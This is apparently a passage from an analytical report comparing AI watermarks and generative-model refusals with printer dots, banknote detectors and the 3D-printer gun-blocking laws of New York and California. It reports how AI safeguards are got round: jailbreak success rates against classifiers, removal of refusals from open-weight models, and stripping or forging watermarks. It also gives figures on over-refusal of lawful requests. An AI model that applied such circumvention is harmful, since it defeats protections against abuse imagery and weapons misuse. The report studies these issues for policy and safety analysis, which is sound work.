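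Google has published code for its text watermark that works with Hugging Face models (InfoQ, 2026). The code helps developers who want to mark their output, but publishing it does not require anyone to use it. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere have worked on building watermarks into an image model's generation process. Such a mark would be harder to leave out by accident, but a user who can alter the model may be able to remove it.

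The few printer owners able to disable the dots would each have changed only one machine, but a programmer who removes the marking step from an AI program can post the altered version online, where thousands of people with no special skill can download it.

### What a missing mark tells a reader

Suppose a website contains 1,000,000 images, and AI made 300,000 of them. Systems that add marks produced 60% of those AI images (180,000), and 90% of the marks survive. A detector that makes no mistakes would find 162,000 marked images.

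The other 838,000 images have no readable mark, but AI made 138,000 of them. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a randomly chosen image is AI-made from 30% to about 16%, which is useful but far from proof that the image is a photograph.

More durable marks would improve this result only a little. Wider adoption would help much more:

| Systems that mark | Marks that survive | AI images among those without a mark |
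|---|---|---|
| 60% of AI images | 90% | 16.5% |
| 60% of AI images | 100% | 14.6% |
| 90% of AI images | 90% | 7.5% |

Positive results would be much more reliable. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 700 of the 700,000 other images, compared with 162,000 correct results. Someone who finds a mark can therefore be fairly confident that AI helped make the image, unless they have reason to suspect a forgery.

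The calculation also assumes that the reader picks an image at random. People usually check an image because it looks suspicious, and a careful hoaxer would choose a system that adds no mark. If every hoaxer did this, readers could learn nothing from a missing mark about whether a particular image was a hoax. OpenAI's public checking tool appropriately gives no definite answer when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

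### Why printer dots lasted and AI marks may not

Tracking dots were reliable marks because the printer's hardware added them and they stayed on the paper. Most owners had no reason to remove them, even if they knew about them. AI marks are in files that people copy, crop and rewrite, and that platforms compress automatically. SynthID marks in pictures survive ordinary changes well, but text watermarks are much weaker. People often edit a passage before sharing it, while few would redraw a printed page.

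People also have more reason to avoid AI marks. A business may not want customers to know that AI made its advertisement, and a student may want to pass off generated text as their own. Rijsbosch and colleagues found visible labels on images from only nine of the 50 systems, and users could avoid the label in five of those nine by changing a setting or paying. In August 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reported that Google had made its visible label optional too, while keeping the invisible one. Customers evidently care about marks they can see. They may care less about a hidden category mark that doesn't spoil the picture or identify them.

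AI providers also have some advantages over printer makers. A hosted service can improve its watermark for all users at once, whereas a manufacturer could not easily change the dots printed by machines it had already sold. If a few hosted services produce most AI images, agreements among them could cover most of the output even though thousands of smaller systems add no marks. Central banks were in a similar position when one Japanese trade association represented all the makers of colour copiers.

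Image providers are moving towards a shared system. Google opened its SynthID detector to the public worldwide on 7 October 2026, and Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that it would soon cover Apple's models as well. Ordinary readers never had a comparable tool for every brand's printer dots. Text providers have made less progress, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral use different schemes or keys.

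With a shared watermark, one successful attack could also affect several companies' images. Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider can update its decoder at any time but cannot change the marks on images that people have already saved and posted. If an attacker learned to forge an old version of the mark, the provider would have to either accept the forgeries or stop trusting the mark on billions of existing images.

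## Compelled refusals in 3D printers and generative models

Marking laws let people generate whatever they like as long as the output carries a mark, but other recent laws require a machine to refuse certain jobs. The closest successor to banknote detection is a New York law on 3D printers, which build objects layer by layer from a design file and can make gun parts. *Manhattan DA Continues to Wage War Against 3D Printers* (2026), an article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, reports that Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, drew this comparison. He said, "You can't print counterfeit money," and asked why the state should then let people print lethal guns.

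### What New York will require

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. She wanted to close what she called the "plastic pipeline" of untraceable guns, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*.

The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale or delivery in the state of any 3D printer without "blocking technology". A companion section, the Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines this as technology capable of ensuring that the printer does not start a job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames, other major components, and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

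A copier copies everything unless it finds the circles printed on banknotes, whereas a 3D printer that follows New York's definition must hold every job until the detector clears it. If the detector crashes or cannot read a file, the printer will have to refuse the job, even if the file describes a door handle.

The law also covers computer-controlled milling machines, which cut a shape out of a solid block. It exempts only gunsmiths who hold both a state and a federal licence and have written authorisation from the attorney general. Other buyers, such as makers of artificial limbs, will not be able to buy an unrestricted machine.

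None of this applies to sales yet. The law sets out four steps:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| State agencies convene a working group of experts | 90 days after the section takes effect |
| The group recommends minimum standards | One year after it convenes |
| The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services issues rules | Nine months after the recommendations |
| The sale ban begins | One year after the rules |

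The steps add up to about three years, so the ban would begin in 2029. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) gives the same date. The ban might never begin, because if the working group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. EFF hopes the group will decide this, but worries that it has no duty to work in public and could favour manufacturers.

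New York may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with companies developing detectors. Those companies would still have to work out how to detect the designs, whereas central banks gave software makers a finished detector.

### California waits for a standard

California's bill on the same subject, AB 2047, was much stricter in June 2026 than when it became law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version. That version gave the state's Department of Justice until September 2028 to publish performance standards, which had to include acceptable rates of missed gun files and of false blocks. From December 2029, anyone selling a printer without a detector would have faced civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Disabling a detector to make guns would have become a crime.

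Legislators then replaced the fixed deadlines with a condition, as Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* explains. The Assembly approved the amended bill 60 to 18 on 31 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026).

Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the sale ban depends on ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for industry. No later than July 2027, the Department of Justice must start checking every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking gun files. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements. The sale ban follows a year later. If ASTM has published no such standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop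 checking.

If the department found a suitable standard at its first check in July 2027 and used all the time allowed, the ban would start in mid-2030. If a standard appeared just before the 2029 deadline, the ban could start as late as mid-2032. The enacted law omits the duty to set acceptable error rates and the new crime, but it is broader in one respect. The June version exempted printers sold only to aerospace, biomedical and engineering companies, whereas the enacted law exempts only printers used to make film and theatre props. The department can add exceptions.

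Both states have therefore mandated a detector that may not work, whereas the copier makers' association accepted the common mark only after Omron had developed it.

### The case for blocking gun parts

Supporters argue that homemade guns are spreading quickly. Lieb (2026), in an Associated Press article on New York's law, cites a federal report on privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and submitted to federal authorities. The number of these guns rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the report did not specify how many were 3D-printed.

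Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored AB 2047, reports a narrower figure, a 1,000% rise in recoveries of 3D-printed guns between 2020 and 2024. Bearing Arms puts Everytown's 2024 count at 173. If both figures cover the same places, there were only about 16 recoveries in 2020. The alarm over colour copiers in the early 1990s also rested on rapid growth from a small base.

A better argument is that compelled refusals might deter beginners. In February 2026, police arrested a San Jose teenager who had two 3D printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Teenagers who cannot legally buy a gun can download a popular design, and some might give up if the printer refused to print it. Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes this as a bet that friction will discourage most would-be gun makers. Central banks made the same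 bet about office workers with colour copiers.

Detection software is probably less effective against printed guns than against copied banknotes. Someone can copy a banknote on impulse by pressing one button, while making a working gun requires a suitable design, other parts and some assembly. Someone prepared to do all that is more persistent than a casual copier, and may well look for a way round the detector.

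Everytown says suitable technology already exists. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells software for comparing 3D shapes, told Lieb that geometric search was "mature" and ready for the task. Physna would benefit from a mandate, so an independent test would be more persuasive. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' measures, but its chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

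### Why a gun part is harder to recognise than a banknote

To print an object, a user first opens a 3D model in a slicer, a program that divides it into thin layers. The slicer then generates G-code, a list of movements for the printer to follow. A typical instruction moves the nozzle from one point to another while pushing out plastic. EFF sliced a simple rectangular part and got a file 173,490 lines long.

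A detector could examine the 3D model in the slicer, where the shape is still easy to measure. But the manufacturer would have to stop the printer from accepting G-code from any other slicer, for example by requiring a cryptographic signature. Owners could use only the manufacturer's slicer, and their printers might become useless if the company closed.

Alternatively, the detector could examine the G-code when it reaches the printer. It would have to reconstruct the object from the movements, and EFF argues that the small computers in many printers cannot do this. Those printers would have to upload every job, including an inventor's unpublished prototype, to a company's server. The CDS can avoid this problem because it runs on the user's own computer.

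Whichever design manufacturers choose, the detector has to distinguish gun parts from other shapes. Central banks marked banknotes so that software could detect them, but nobody adds a common signal to gun designs, and the people who publish them have no reason to start, so the detector can only compare shapes. EFF points out that a gun is not "a highly specific design like paper currency", since countless shapes can perform the same few mechanical functions.

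A counterfeiter also has less freedom than a gun maker. A fake $20 note must look like a real one, or nobody will accept it. A gun part only has to work, so its maker can change its appearance, divide it into pieces or add material to remove later. Most people could not design a part that the detector would miss, but once a skilled user had published one, anyone could download it.

Lawful objects can look like gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that a printer might block a harmless pipe or an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part for converting a rifle into a machine gun. Some toys and film props are meant to look like guns.

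The security expert Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, sympathises with the goal but thinks the method "just won't work". He compares it to the software meant to stop people copying music and films, which also tried to prevent general-purpose computers from doing one particular thing. The comparison fits printers that owners can reprogram. Weinberg (2026) notes that most 3D printers run open-source software and that people can build a printer from widely available parts, so a single software update could remove the detector. Banknote detection did not face this problem in copiers, because a few manufacturers controlled both the machine and its software.

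These objections show that blocking would be much easier to avoid than Photoshop's refusal, and more likely to obstruct people who are doing nothing wrong. Blocking might still stop some people, since even a detector that recognised only the most popular gun files would inconvenience beginners who used them.

The same system could also block other objects. A 3D-printer detector would need only another entry in its library, whereas a banknote detector cannot protect a new kind of document until someone prints a signal on it. Neither state plans to extend its system this way, but EFF fears that companies could use it to stop people from printing spare parts, and Farrar mentions concern about protest items, such as the 3D-printed whistles used at demonstrations against US immigration raids.

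### Fifty thousand false blocks

Like banknotes among the pictures people open in Photoshop, gun parts are a tiny share of what people print, so even a fairly accurate detector will be wrong most of the time. Suppose that people send 10 million jobs to their printers, and 100 of them are gun parts. A detector catches 90% of the gun parts and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else:

- Correct blocks: 90% of 100 = 90
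- False blocks: 0.5% of 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

Only about one block in 560 would be correct. These numbers are invented, but the result does not depend much on the exact number of gun parts. With 1,000 of them, the detector would make 900 correct blocks and still make about 50,000 false ones.

The rate of wrong flags matters far more:

| Lawful jobs wrongly flagged | Correct blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
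| 0.5% | 90 | 50,000 |
| 0.05% | 90 | 5,000 |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 |

For correct blocks to be as common as false ones, the detector could wrongly flag only about one lawful job in 111,000. Engineers can get closer to that rate by blocking only files that match a known gun design almost exactly. But a small change to the design would then get it through, and the detector would catch fewer than 90% of gun parts.

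The central banks' watermark largely spared Photoshop this choice, but no comparable trick is available for pipes and hooks.

A manufacturer could let users appeal, but someone would have to review the designs. At five minutes each, 50,000 appeals would take more than 4,000 hours, and the reviewers would see thousands of private designs to confirm 90 gun parts.

### The European ban on "nudifiers"

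The European Union has also made refusals compulsory, in this case for generative models. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, adds to the AI Act's prohibited practices the generation of child sexual abuse material and of realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

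It covers more than the apps known as nudifiers, which advertise that they can undress people in photographs. According to Cobalt, a provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

1. It intends the system to produce such material.
2. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the system has no built-in safety measures to prevent it.

A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its provider never intended this use. If users can upload a colleague's photograph, ask for a nude version and reliably get one, the provider cannot defend itself by pointing out that most customers use the system for harmless purposes. Businesses that use someone else's system are covered only if they use it for the prohibited purpose, and material that arises incidentally does not count.

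The ban's condition about safety measures makes it narrower than the banknote law the ECB once wanted. Felten objected that the draft of that law covered almost every device able to handle an image. Nearly every image generator could produce a prohibited picture if its provider took no precautions, but the AI rule lets providers that take them stay on the market.

It is less clear how well the precautions must work. Suppose people make 10,000 forbidden requests a day and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them. The system would still produce ten illegal images a day. If anyone could repeat the trick that produced them, the images would be foreseeable and reproducible, even though the provider plainly has safety measures. Regulators and courts will have to decide when such measures are too weak to count. California's June bill would at least have required officials to set acceptable error rates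 for gun detectors.

Fines for prohibited AI practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not require image generators to refuse to make them.

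In February 2025 the British government proposed making it illegal to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. That November it added a plan to let authorised testers check whether models would produce such material. Such testing had been legally risky for developers, because a model that failed the test could produce an illegal image.

### How a generative model refuses

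Photoshop detects banknotes with a single module that returns yes or no. Providers of generative models usually combine several refusal mechanisms, because no signal in a request reliably shows that it is forbidden.

Developers who train the model to refuse also train it on harmless requests that look suspicious, so that it learns to answer those. The model generalises from the examples, which lets it refuse requests it has never seen but also makes its mistakes hard to predict.

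Separate filters provide further checks. An input filter checks the prompt and any uploaded picture before the model starts work, and an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. The output filter is particularly useful for images because an innocent-sounding prompt can produce a forbidden picture.

If the model refuses 90% of forbidden requests and an output filter catches 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But if each check also wrongly stops 0.5% of lawful requests, the two together stop almost 1%. The 1% failure rate for forbidden requests assumes that the checks fail independently, but wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise the answer from the filter.

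The provider of a hosted service can also limit repeated attempts by acting against accounts. Someone whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. A user can get around this by opening new accounts, but that takes effort and sometimes a new phone number or payment card.

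The provider of a hosted model can also change its rules within days. In January 2026 the social network X announced that its chatbot, Grok, would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, after users had used it to make sexualised images of women and children. The episode also showed why a law might cover general systems, since Grok was a mainstream chatbot and X tightened its safeguards only after a public outcry.

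### How often model refusals fail

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic studied filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons, measuring both the attacks they missed and the ordinary requests they wrongly refused. It tested a Claude model on 10,000 computer-written prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with filters on both input and output. On ordinary traffic, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

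That increase would mean 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million requests, not far below the 50,000 false blocks in the 3D-printer example. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version, or 5,000 in 10 million. Model filters are evidently blocking fewer lawful users as they improve. However, these filters covered a narrow set of dangerous subjects, so the rates are weak evidence about filters for sexual images.

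People can also write more inventive attacks than computers do. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge within a week. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that its testers could defeat the safeguards of every system they examined, though the time they needed varied greatly. For biological misuse, it rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will stop most casual users, but not a determined group.

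A model's rate of false refusals depends heavily on which lawful requests researchers test. For *XSTest* (2024), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of them. It would have refused a much smaller share of everyday requests, because few of those resemble requests for weapons advice. These errors most affect people whose lawful work involves dangerous subjects, including nurses and security researchers, much as Photoshop's detector mainly hindered designers.

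### Whether image generators check for banknotes

It is unclear whether image generators check for banknotes. No major provider is known to have announced that it uses the CDS. A provider could run the CDS on uploaded pictures, and it should recognise a scan of a protected note as it does in Photoshop.

The CDS would probably work less well on a note drawn by the model itself. A generator can imitate the portrait and colours without reproducing the faint watermark in the original artwork. It might also draw the small circles slightly out of position, and copiers recognise them only in the exact arrangement. A generated note could therefore lack the signals that older detectors rely on and pass through both Photoshop and a copier.

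To stop this, a provider could train a filter to recognise anything that looks like money. The filter would no longer depend on the central bank's signal, but it would have to distinguish a forgery from a board-game note, a cartoon or an illustration for a news article. Restricting a generative model can therefore require judgement even for banknotes, the easiest target to specify.

### From banknotes to dangerous knowledge

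A refusal works best when a detector can recognise its target without guessing what the user intends. On that basis, five common targets fall into this order, from the easiest to the hardest:

| Target | What a detector can look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | A signal added by the issuer | Notes without the signal |
| Known abuse images | The fingerprint of a catalogued picture | Cannot recognise new pictures |
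| New abuse images | What the picture shows | Age can be hard to judge |
| Gun parts | Similarity to known designs | Lawful parts with similar shapes |
| Dangerous knowledge | The meaning and likely use of an answer | The same facts have lawful uses |

Banknotes come first because central banks designed their signal for machines to detect. A hosted image service could run a detector on uploads without customers installing anything, but users of an open-weight image model can leave the detector out, as GIMP users could.

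Known abuse images have no built-in signal, but investigators can catalogue the ones they find. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, converts each picture into a fingerprint that changes little if someone resizes or recompresses the file. Hosted providers can check uploads against a list of these fingerprints without keeping the original pictures, then block matches and report the senders. Developers of open-weight models can use the list to remove known images from their training data, but once they release a model, they cannot make anyone run the check.

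New abuse images are not in the catalogue, so a filter must classify them by their content. The law makes this somewhat easier than classifying a gun part, because a realistic sexual image of a child has no lawful counterpart that differs only in its purpose. A filter can still misclassify a young-looking adult as a child, or the reverse. Sexual images of adults are much harder to classify, because the picture doesn't show whether the person consented. A hosted provider can avoid that question by refusing to make sexual images of any real person, though this also blocks images of people who consent. For open-weight models, the most durable precaution is to leave sexual images out of the training data, although users can later retrain the model on their own collection.

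Gun parts are even harder to identify because a pipe and a barrel can have the same shape. A hosted design service could check the whole conversation for a request for a rifle, but the G-code sent to a printer doesn't contain that request. If the user runs an open-weight model and a printer with open-source software, nobody else can refuse the request.

**Dangerous knowledge** is the least well-defined target. The same description of how a virus spreads can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Much of this knowledge is also in textbooks, so the filter has to judge how much an answer adds to what the user could easily find. Hosted providers can give verified researchers wider access than other users. That would address a complaint Adobe never resolved in Photoshop, from designers who had permission to reproduce banknotes.

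Open-weight models offer no such control. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that a small change to the parameters could largely switch off refusals in 13 open chat models, with little effect on their other abilities. Training a model to refuse doesn't remove its underlying knowledge, so anyone who removes the refusals can still access it.

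Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive retraining on the missing subject, and filtering hardly reduced its general abilities. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.
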